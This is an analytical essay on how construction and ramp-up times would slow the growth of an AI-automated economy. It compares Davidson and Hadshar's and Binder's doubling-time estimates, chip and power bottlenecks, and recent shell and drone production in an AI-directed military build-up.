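A factory under construction ties up steel, machines and labour but makes nothing until it opens. Construction times therefore limit how fast industry can grow by turning its output into more factories. Davidson and Hadshar, and separately Binder, have estimated how soon a fully automated economy could double its output. Both estimates are about a year, and both treat slow construction as a minor drag on growth.

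### A simple model of the delay

The model in this subsection is an illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose an economy's factories and machines produce new factories and machines worth 80 percent of their own value each year, after paying for materials and replacing whatever wears out. If the new capital started work at once, the capital stock would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year and double in 0.87 years (the natural logarithm of 2, 0.693, divided by 0.8). This is less than the 1.25 years the original stock would need to reproduce itself alone, because new machines help build the next ones.

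Now suppose that every investment waits *L* years before it produces anything. The capital that opens today came from the stock that existed *L* years ago, which was smaller. If *K*(*t*) is the stock at time *t* and *r* is the yearly yield of new capital (0.8 here), the stock grows each year by

*r* · *K*(*t* − *L*).

When the stock grows at a steady rate *g*, the stock of *L* years ago was smaller than today's by the factor e^(−*gL*). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

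*g* = *r* · e^(−*gL*).

Since *g* appears on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to try values. For a two-year wait, 0.377 works. At that rate, the stock two years ago was 47 percent of today's, and 80 percent of that is about 37.7 percent, which matches the value tried.

| Wait (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | First doubling from a standing start (years) |
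|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Increasing the construction time 16-fold, from three months to four years, makes the doubling time only two and a half times as long. A delay reduces growth less when growth is slower, because the stock of a few years ago is then closer in size to today's.

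The last column is for an economy that starts investing today with no projects under way. With a four-year wait, nothing opens until year four, and the first doubling takes another 1.25 years. Real economies always have some projects under way, so they would double sooner. Even so, long waits cause the most delay at the start, before plants are opening steadily.

The model uses a gestation lag, the average time between investing capital and getting output from it. This lag is shorter than the construction time because builders spend the money gradually, paying for the roof months after the foundations.

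### Davidson and Hadshar's two methods

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robots and other machines could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies, with no other change in technology.

Their first method compares the value of physical capital with the value of what it produces in a year. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would also cost something, but Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation outweighs this. Better control by AI could raise productivity enough to shorten the doubling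 time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the first doubling would take a year or less.

They also note that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but call this a small factor because very ambitious factories have opened in less than a year "when people are really trying". The simple model can be used to check this. Its yield is 2.6 divided by 5.4, or 0.48 a year, which doubles the stock in 1.4 years with no waiting. That is less than their two years because new capital helps to make more. A factory that takes two years to build has a wait of about one year, which brings the doubling time back up to 2.0 years. Their estimate leaves out both the compounding and the wait, and these omissions cancel almost exactly.

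If AI then doubled productivity, the doubling time would fall to about 1.2 years with factories that take two years to open, and 1.0 years with factories that take one. The estimate of about a year holds if AI brings at least the lower of the two productivity gains and factories open in a year. With today's productivity and factories that take two years to open, the calculated doubling time is two years.

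The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider this estimate too simple. Today's price of a robot assumes that its maker spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the robot population doubled in one year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the robot's cost would be ten times as high. Building quickly also costs more. They find that neither problem matters much once the doubling time is about two years, so they raise the estimate to one to two years. They then halve it, assuming that half of today's cost is human thinking that AI would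 do cheaply, which brings it back to a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

The paper's main text says the doubling time would be on the order of a year, and a forum summary says that physical infrastructure could replicate itself "about once per year". But the appendix with the calculations ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades" after considering how events might go in practice. It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

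A larger gap in the first method is that it covers only manufacturing. Factories also need power stations, mines and construction firms, whose capital has to grow too. Estimating by how much requires data on what every industry buys from every other.

### Binder's input-output model

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder takes the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which divide the economy into about 400 industries, and adds data on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He then assumes that robots and computers do all the work, that producers use the same methods as today, and that the economy puts all its output into growth.

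John von Neumann developed the mathematics for finding the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can expand. Suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, wears out 10 cents of equipment and needs 50 cents' worth of plant. That leaves 40 cents, enough to equip another 80 cents of yearly output, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. With 400 industries, the calculation also has to find the mix that allows the fastest growth, because mining more ore than the steelworks can use, for example, doesn't add to it.

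*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a range of growth rates that depend on how many hours the plants run. The doubling times below leave out construction lags.

| Use of existing plants | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Full output within today's shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Staffed day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 |

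The figure of 0.79 is therefore already based on factories that run round the clock, and on robot bodies that cost $30,000 and each do the work of about four people. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect the growth rate significantly, but in his own figures the rate falls by about 40 percent.

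In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The economy in 1950 still looked much like the one he had measured. Binder applies the tables to an economy unlike any that has existed, in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today.

He accounts for construction lags by having the economy set aside more of its current output for new capital, because capital that enters service in a year's time must serve a larger economy than today's. Faster growth increases the amount that must be set aside, which in turn slows growth, so he repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. He treats buildings separately from other capital because they take longer to build. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

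| Average wait for equipment | Buildings: no wait | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With a six-month delay for both buildings and equipment, his model gives a growth rate of 0.58, and the simple model with a single delay gives 0.59. The results are close because the extra detail in his model mainly affects the growth rate without delays.

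Binder assumes that materials wait, on average, for half the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so the average is three months. He thinks robot crews and AI planning could cut construction to three to six months, making the average wait roughly two to three months.

His overall estimate assumes a longer wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. It also allows for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. With plants running day and night, the growth rate is 0.59 a year and the doubling time is 1.2 years. An economy that put only half its output into growth would take about 20 months to double. A government preparing for war could hold consumption down further than that, as governments did in the Second World War.

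Binder's tables cover the United States, and he got comparable results for other rich countries. When a reader asked about China, he replied that he couldn't find reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry relies more on labour, which the robots would replace.

### Electricity and the first doubling

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too few capital goods. Construction would have to grow from about 5 percent of output to 20 percent, and machinery to roughly 16 times its present share. Binder modelled this change using 71 broader industry groups. In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand at each moment while holding consumption at its present level.

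Electricity expands more slowly than any other important industry. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small and the planner can direct a large part of the economy's output to them. Power supply is already a big industry, and each extra unit of output needs an expensive plant. Every other industry uses energy, so Binder treats it as the best single measure of how much the economy has grown.

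If existing plants run day and night, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double without any construction lag. According to Binder, lags of six months for buildings and just over a month for equipment raise that to about four years, and the next doubling takes another two. An economy with AI ready on the first day of its expansion would thus take about six years to quadruple its electricity supply.

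The time to the first doubling depends more on construction time than the steady growth rate does. A two-year build, which corresponds to an average wait of one year, raises the first doubling from about four years to 5.6. If the country also invests no more than 30 percent of its output, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Two years is an ordinary build time for a Western factory, so Binder's four years is closer to what a country could do if it already built as fast as China.

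American power stations generate about 500 GW on average, so doubling their output in four years would mean adding roughly 125 GW of average output each year. GE Vernova ships about 17 GW of gas turbines a year worldwide. If the United States used only solar power, it would need about 500 GW of new panels a year, even if all of them were in sunny deserts. That is nearly twice what China installed in 2024, and the United States would also need batteries to supply power at night.

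The long-run growth rate also depends on the power source. Binder calculates that the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 if the economy runs entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030, and to 0.50 if it runs on nuclear power. In either case, the economy doubles in about a year and a half. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is nowhere near enough for a reliable supply. The solar plant described in the discussion of gas turbines needs about 15 hours of storage to get through an ordinary night, so the rate for solar power would be lower than 0.45 unless batteries became much cheaper or factories stopped at night.

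### Real construction times in the model

Binder's six-month best case is based on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took ten months to become ready for production. Correcting this would raise the doubling time in the simple model by only about a month, because the average wait would be five months instead of three.

The robot crews are a bigger assumption, because a country would have few such robots at first. He expects production to climb from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. Until then, people would build most of the new plants, including the robot factories, at about the present pace.

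Taking half the construction time as the wait also leaves out the ramp-up. If a plant's output rises steadily from nothing to its full level over two years, it loses a year of full output, so the wait should also include half of the ramp-up. The next table applies this rule to plants and equipment described earlier. For each, it uses the simple model with a yield of 0.8 to show how fast the economy would double if all of its capital had the same wait.

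| What the wait is based on | Average wait (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-built factory, 6 months | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Typical Chinese factory, 1 year | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Typical Western factory, 2 years | 1 | 1.4 |
| Combined-cycle gas power station, 2.5 years | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Leading-edge fab, 2.5 years to build and 1.5 to ramp up | 2 | 1.8 |
| Large transformer, the whole 128-week lead time | 2.5 | 2.0 |
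| Panasonic's Nevada cell plant, 31 months to build and 3 years to ramp up | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Large gas turbine, a whole five-year lead time | 5 | 2.9 |

The two rows for whole lead times overstate how much these delays slow growth. While a transformer order sits in the queue, the manufacturer has not cut the steel or wound the copper, so hardly any capital is idle. Only the roughly 11 weeks of factory work tie up materials. The queues mainly slow growth in the first years, until manufacturers have expanded.

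The fab row is probably a little too slow, because most of a fab's cost is equipment that arrives late in the project. In the example schedule for an American fab, money is spent on the building about 15 months before the first production and on machines about six months before, for an average of eight. Half of the 18-month ramp-up adds nine months, making 17 in total, compared with 21 for half of the whole 42 months. Including the time that ASML and other toolmakers take to build the machines would add back a couple of months.

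Even if all capital took as long to build as a leading-edge fab, the economy would double in under two years. Construction times alone can't turn explosive growth into ordinary growth. For the simple model to grow at 3 percent a year with the same yield, every investment would have to take more than a century to start producing.

The yield matters at least as much as the wait. With a three-month wait, halving the yield from 0.8 to 0.4, roughly what Binder finds when robots and computing cost ten times as much, raises the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.9 years. Keeping the yield at 0.8 and lengthening the wait from three months to two years raises the doubling time to 1.8 years. Whether doubling takes one year or two therefore depends on what the robots cost and how many hours they run, as well as how long the factories take to build.

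The model also requires robots that can do nearly all the physical work. If AI only directed human workers, a country could raise its output through better organisation, perhaps by a large factor, but it couldn't make more workers. It would soon have more factories than it could staff, and building more would add little. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat AI-directed human labour as a one-time gain and give doubling times only for the robot stage that follows.

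### Whether chips would hold everything up

Robots and the AI that controls them need chips, and fabs are among the slowest plants to build. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series wrote that doubling the production of leading-edge chips might be the main limit on doubling physical capital. Doubling chip production every year with today's technology could be hard. The reader still thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

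Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. An economy can also compensate for a slow industry by building more of it. If fabs take two years longer to pay off than other plants, a planner starts more of them earlier.

The simple model can show what that costs. Suppose that a tenth of all capital waits two years and the rest waits three months. The economy has to make each kind of capital in advance for the larger stock it will join, so the growth rate satisfies

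*g* · (0.9 · e^(0.25*g*) + 0.1 · e^(2*g*)) = 0.8.

The growth rate is then about 0.59 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, compared with 1.0 if everything waited three months. If the slow tenth waited four years, the doubling time would be about 1.5 years. A tenth is a generous share, since electronics of every kind make up 6.4 percent of output in Binder's growth economy. On these assumptions, Binder is right that a slow industry adds a few months to each doubling.

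The reader wasn't persuaded and asked whether a huge increase in spending could really make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. Chips might also become the limit after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder conceded that he hadn't looked into this in detail. His tables count chipmaking as part of a larger industry, so a chip shortage might not show up in them.

Overbuilding works only if someone can expand the slow industry, and chips depend on a long chain of suppliers. ASML's new plant, for example, won't open until 2029. The fabs that use its machines take three to five years to build and ramp up, although builders could start them early enough to be ready when the machines arrive. A supplier's decision to expand could therefore take five years or more to produce many extra chips.

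If the economy doubled every year and output of EUV machines grew by the 30 percent a year that ASML plans, after three years the economy would be eight times as large but would get only 2.2 times as many new EUV machines each year, or about a quarter as many per unit of economic output. However, ASML chose that growth rate in a market where it fears a slump and has to recruit people. A state with AI engineers and guaranteed orders could presumably increase production faster.

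*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer, gives a much lower estimate. It argues that even AI with humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 percent in the next two or three years. Chip output would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The main reason given is the need to test on real wafers. Testing will make each new process take time, but it is less of an obstacle to copying a process that already works, which is what a state that only wanted more chips would do.

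In their workshop paper *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. Because of the shortage, they think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to give the world more than 10^36 calculations' worth of total AI computing by 2034. If AI could replace the missing engineers, this limit would weaken, which supports Binder's argument, but the limits set by machines and supplier factories would remain.

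Another reader asked whether leading-edge chips needed separate treatment, since EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. This distinction seems the most useful in the exchange. Many of the chips in motors, power supplies and missiles are of the older kinds, while the data centres that run the AI use leading-edge ones. If leading-edge chips ran short, the economy could have plenty of robot bodies but too little computing to control them, unless AI software became more efficient.

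### The case for much slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to American output over a decade. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

Construction times can't explain a gap of that size. The two sides start from different premises about what AI will be able to do. Binder says that estimates like Acemoglu's assume AI will keep roughly its 2023 abilities for ten years, and that economists have mostly declined to ask what would happen if AI could do all the work. In the technical series he writes that a forecast of slow growth is, in effect, a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that this "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics."

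That claim matters because Binder attributes today's slow growth to a shortage of workers. Rich economies consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless, because there would be nobody to work in them. If robots could fill the jobs, the reason for consuming so much and investing so little would largely disappear. If they could do only some of the jobs, that reason would weaken but remain, and growth would be somewhere between the two forecasts.

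Sceptics also appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant points out that transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution have not brought explosive growth. He still thinks very fast growth has some chance of happening again, because some countries grew at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3 percent a year, which should make much higher rates look less plausible.

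Binder replies that earlier technologies left people in every factory, so the size of the workforce still limited growth. That answers the historical argument only if AI and robots remove the need for workers, which nobody has yet shown in a factory, let alone across an economy. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly argued that Binder's calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little idea of how likely it is.

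Binder thinks growth could continue for some time even if a few tasks remained impossible to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom robots had replaced elsewhere could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before there were too few workers. The argument works best if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, which isn't true of winding transformers or finding faults in a cell plant. If those jobs were among the last that robots could do, a shortage of workers would appear long before production had grown 20-fold.

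## What the records imply for an AI-directed military build-up

Governments care about growth rates partly because a country whose industry grows faster can arm faster. The argument that construction times would hold back even a country far ahead in AI goes like this:

- Military power rests on how many weapons a country can make.
- To make many more weapons, a country needs new plants.
- New plants take about as long to open as past ones did, even if AI directs the work.
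- An AI lead therefore produces more weapons only after that delay.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but they hold better for some weapons and some wars than for others.

### Military power without new output

Binder argues that a country's power depends very closely on its output. In his view, an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and need ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a much larger one without it.

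AI can also add to military power without new factories. A country could install better software on its existing drones within days. Binder mentions that the US government briefly restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, because it was so good at hacking. A state with the best hacking tools could attack a rival's power grid while its own new plants were still under construction.

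Software can't replace ammunition in a long war. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), which Altman (2026) quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, audits US production of its standard artillery shell. Gifts to Ukraine, foreign sales and training have taken more than 3.6 million shells out of American stocks since Russia invaded in 2022. The US Army was making 36,000 a month in March 2026. Replacing the shells at that rate would take 100 months, even if none were used in the meantime. At the Army's goal of 100,000 a month, it would take three years.

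### Which weapons need new plants

| Product | What it needs | Quickest way to make more |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Workshops, small batteries, older kinds of chip | More workshops |
| Artillery shells | Steel forges, explosives, filling plants | More shifts and machines at existing plants |
| Guided missiles | Older kinds of chip, rocket motors, explosives | More shifts at existing plants |
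| Humanoid robots | Assembly plants, precision gearboxes | Converted car plants |
| AI data centres | Leading-edge chips, transformers, power stations | Taking over civilian data centres |

Drones depend least on new plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours each, 200 million small attack drones would need 40 GWh of batteries, or 1 percent of what the world's cell plants can nominally make in a year. Denain and Rivière expect the first shortages to be of propellers, which are easy to make, and possibly chips. But attack drones also need warheads, so a state that made tens of millions of these drones would need far more explosives.

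Robots would take longer. Each joint needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that all the suitable reducers made today would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. The world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If a surge began at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, a year's output of three million would replace 12 million workers, about as many as American manufacturing employs, but production would take three years from the start of the surge to reach that rate.

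A state could immediately get more computing for its armed forces by taking over civilian data centres. To get more than existing chips provide, it would need new chips from leading-edge fabs, which are among the slowest plants to build, and power to run those chips. The argument that construction times limit a build-up therefore applies best to AI computing and worst to drones.

Shells lie in between. The US Army raised its output from 14,000 a month to 36,000 by expanding and modernising forges and filling plants. Its newest forging plant contributed nothing to the increase. Converting civilian factories also helps. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, is refitting a former car parts factory in Neuss to make air-defence turrets and satellites, according to dpa's *Rheinmetall macht viel mehr Geschäft, senkt aber Prognose* (2026). Much of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect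 from AI-directed human labour would also come from existing plants. If the gain were only a quarter as large, a state could still more than double its output of many weapons before it opened a new factory.

### How fast output has grown since 2022

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden shock forced factories to raise output, and compared yearly growth before and after. American output of tanks and synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year in the Second World War, although the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Their two recent cases, both from the war in Ukraine, are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by live video, and artillery shells.

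According to official statements, the US Army took about four years to increase shell production to 36,000 a month. Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, said in August 2025 that Europe could make six times as many shells as two years earlier, Army Technology reported.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, whole world | 11% | 32% | 2.5 years |
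| Shells, United States and EU | About 0 | 70% | 1.3 years |
| Shells, United States alone | No figure | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Shell capacity, Europe | No figure | 145% | 0.8 years |

The drone figure looks strangely low given how fast Ukraine's own production grew, probably because it covers the whole world, including countries that weren't at war. Rutte's figure is too high. He was speaking at the opening of a shell plant, and he counted what factories could make rather than what they made. The American figure is the most reliable because it counts finished shells, and it shows the slowest growth.

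These surges happened without advanced AI, so an AI-directed build-up could be faster. They show what money and urgency achieved when most of the growth could come from existing sites. Output can double in about a year from a very low base, the rate Binder expects for a whole automated economy, but that rate may not last. Rheinmetall's plants aimed to make 700,000 shells in 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Revenue Target as Project Delays and Naval Cancellation Bite*, the company now plans a capacity of 1 to 1.1 million, instead of up to 1.5 million. If output reaches that level in 2030, it will have grown by 7 to 9 percent a year. The company wants to make mostly long-range shells, which sell for more, and the lower target lets it avoid paying for another powder plant, which a state that wanted as many shells as possible would have built.

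### Two shell plants built in a hurry

Governments at war might build plants much faster than civilian records suggest. Comparing two large shell plants begun since 2022 helps test this, because their planned output was almost the same.

| | Mesquite, Texas | Unterlüß, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First order, November 2022 | Groundbreaking, February 2024 |
| Opening ceremony | May 2024 | August 2025 |
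| Planned output | 30,000 shell bodies a month (360,000 a year) | 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026, up to 350,000 in 2027 |
| Result | No acceptable shell body by March 2026 | First shells for Ukraine in July 2026, about 80,000 unsold that November |

The Mesquite plant opened 18 months after the first order, which is fast for a Western factory. At the ceremony, Christine Wormuth, the Army's civilian head, called it an important example of how the service was modernising its factories (U.S. Army, *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility*, 2024). General Dynamics, the only American maker of these shell bodies in 2022, built the plant. It proposed using machines from a Turkish firm, Repkon, that spin the steel and squeeze it into shape, instead of copying its old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

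Repkon appealed because it had a production line ready to ship. But ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026) reports that Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made of different steel. The Army ordered three lines, although the people it and General Dynamics sent to Turkey never saw a full one working. In Texas the presses misshaped nearly every shell, the spinning machine often cracked the steel, and robot arms caught fire. General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines by August 2025, when the Army halted two of the lines.

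The company says it met or exceeded its requirements, and its spokesman called ProPublica's account misleading. But the Army agreed with the inspector general's report, which found that the plant had not made an acceptable part 40 months after the first order. The Army lifted the halt in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026). General Dynamics will now spend $200 million of its own money and part with Repkon, according to Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026). The Army had already paid $533 million.

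Congress had let the Army skip competitive bidding and start work before agreeing the terms. These waivers saved time at the start, but they also removed reviews that might have exposed the problem. An AI adviser could have pointed out within hours that the machines didn't match the shell, but the Army already knew this. Its officials told the inspector general that the plant was a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Army had not tested the right steel on a real machine. A month or two of testing in Turkey would have been a small delay compared with the three years that followed.

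Mesquite's failure held up the whole programme because a shell needs a metal body before it can be filled with explosive. Army Times (2026) reported that shell bodies are the limiting factor for the Army's goal of 100,000 shells a month, which it had aimed to reach by October 2025. Without Mesquite, the Army expected its three other forging plants to reach only 71,000 a month by September 2026.

Rheinmetall did better in Unterlüß, where it already had its largest site. Janes reported that test production began about 15 months after groundbreaking, which is closer to a typical Chinese build than to a Western one. The original plan was for 200,000 shells a year at €300 million, according to ASDNews' *Shoring Up National Security Preparedness* (2024), but by the opening Rheinmetall (2025) was promising up to 350,000 for almost €500 million.

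Useful output came much later than test production. The first shells from Unterlüß for Ukraine, a number in the low five figures, were on their way by July 2026, according to Rheinmetall's *From Unterlüß to the Ukraine* (2026). That was 29 months after groundbreaking. In late September the company still expected the plant to make 140,000 shells that year, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. Five weeks later, Rheinmetall cut its sales forecast, partly because the approval of new batches of artillery ammunition would probably be late (Rheinmetall's *Anpassung der Gesamtjahreserwartung aufgrund wahrscheinlicher Verzögerungen bei der Beauftragung für das Boxer-Projekt* (2026)). A pilot batch slipped into 2027, and Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, told investors that this left about 80,000 rounds at Unterlüß that the company couldn't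 sell.

If Rheinmetall had already made those rounds, the plant was working reasonably well and the delay came from the approval. An arms plant needs approval for a new shell much as a fab needs to qualify its process. Because a government is both customer and regulator, it could accept untested shells in an emergency, at the risk that some would fail to explode or would explode in the barrel.

Both plants were built faster than most Western factories, so haste did shorten construction. It did not shorten the stage after opening, which took about a year at Unterlüß and is still under way at Mesquite. Rheinmetall has allowed for this stage in Lithuania, where it plans to spend the rest of 2026 qualifying the lines and to raise output gradually from 2027, according to *Groundbreaking ceremony in Baisogala* from Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation.

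Ukraine received shells from Unterlüß 53 months after the invasion, and here too, much of the wait (24 months) came before construction began. AI could help a government decide sooner, but better advice might not have shortened this delay. European governments knew in 2022 that Ukraine needed shells, but they and their suppliers were slow to commit money.

### What a government can do that a firm cannot

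A government can order a transformer maker to serve it first, whereas a company in the queue can only wait or pay more. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US company that receives a priority order must accept it and, if necessary, deliver it before its civilian orders. A second, higher rating puts the most urgent military programmes ahead of other military programmes.

The transformer factory in the earlier example makes 100 transformers a year and has 200 orders waiting. If the government orders 50 and joins the back of the queue, they arrive between the end of the second year and the middle of the third. With a priority order, they arrive in the first six months, two years sooner, but each of the 200 earlier orders arrives six months later. The factory's output doesn't change, so the government's gain of 100 transformer-years (50 transformers, two years each) equals the other customers'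 loss (200 transformers, half a year each).

Priority orders are still worth using if the orders they displace matter less. A shopping centre can wait, but a displaced order may be for a chemical plant that makes an ingredient of explosives, and delaying that would delay the government's own shells. AI could be a real help in working out which of 200 customers supply the weapons programme through several layers of suppliers, because this takes a lot of data and patience. An American priority order also can't compel ASML in the Netherlands, Siemens Energy in Germany or Mitsubishi in Japan, so Washington would need help from their governments.

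Waiving permits saves more time than priority orders do, because it doesn't delay other projects. Design and permits took 14 months for the American fab in the example. The saving happens only once, at the start, and exposes neighbours to more noise, pollution or risk.

A government can also pay for plants that stand partly idle in peacetime, which few companies will do for long, but the United States let its shell industry shrink for decades before 2022. Filling plants are cheap to keep in reserve. The Army spent $36 million on one in Parsons, Kansas, that can fill 12,000 shells a month (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). That is about a fifteenth of what it paid for Mesquite.

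Spare capacity at one stage of production raises output only if the other stages have it too. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, which Altman takes as a sign that it will pass its goal of 100,000. But if the forges stay at 71,000 shell bodies a month, about half the filling capacity will sit unused. Similarly, more cells from China's idle battery plants would add drones only if there were also enough motors and warheads.

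### What could exist after 6, 12, 24 and 48 months

Suppose that China and the United States each decide on a military build-up on 1 January 2027. Both have sites and designs ready, waive permit requirements and break ground at once. People do the physical work, and AI does not shorten the ordinary build times given in earlier sections.

| Time after the decision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
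| 6 months (July 2027) | More drones from existing plants, idle battery lines restarting | More drones from workshops, extra shifts, first converted car plants nearly ready |
| 12 months (January 2028) | First new assembly plants, first large transformers ordered after the decision | Converted car plants running, some solar sites with batteries |
| 24 months (January 2029) | New cell plants near full output, first wafers from new fabs for older chips | First new assembly plants, piston engines and some small turbines for power |
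| 48 months (January 2031) | Fabs for older chips at full output, leading-edge fabs still without EUV machines | New cell plants 16 months into their ramp-up, most new leading-edge fabs in volume production but few at full output |

These dates are optimistic for both countries, because neither would have every site and design ready, and each plant would compete with the others for crews and machines. Chinese companies have recently opened many cell and assembly plants, so China's dates for those are better supported than its dates for fabs. The fab dates rest on VerWey's averages, which include fabs run by foreign firms.

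In the first two years, most new output would come from projects that were under way before the decision. TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, should reach volume production within nine months of the decision, but only because the company started building it in 2022. A leader can't go back and start more such projects. Even with a priority order for a large gas turbine, an American power station built around it could hardly open before 2029 because construction takes so long.

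To see how build times affect the number of weapons, suppose China and the United States each start building a plant every month, and each plant makes a million drones a year. Chinese plants open after 12 months and American ones after 24. For simplicity, every plant runs at full speed from the day it opens.

| Drones made since the decision (millions) | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
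| China, plants open after 12 months | 6.5 | 25 | 55.5 |
| United States, plants open after 24 months | 0 | 6.5 | 25 |
| United States with AI, plants open after 18 months | 1.8 | 14.3 | 38.8 |

In the third row, AI lets the United States build 1.33 times as fast, the gain found earlier for a project that must wait 18 months for its machines. China is still ahead after four years in this example, even without such AI. The United States would catch up only if AI let it build twice as fast, which was possible in the earlier example if no machines were late. An American lead in AI could therefore be worth less to a drone programme than China's experience in building factories. The example leaves out existing plants and workshops. The United States could narrow the gap by starting more plants each month, if it had the crews.

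### What a lead would be worth

Binder and the researchers at Forethought expect a short lead to grow into dominance. Davidson and Hadshar write that if the industrial explosion is fast, the nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. They also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

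Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether one country could outgrow the whole world and why twice a rival's gross domestic product (GDP) could mean a 30-year lead in technology. The 30-year figure may come from ordinary growth, since an economy that grows at 2.3 percent a year doubles in about that time. But a country that doubles its output by copying today's factories gets twice as many of today's weapons. To get the weapons of 30 years from now, it would also need research to speed up.

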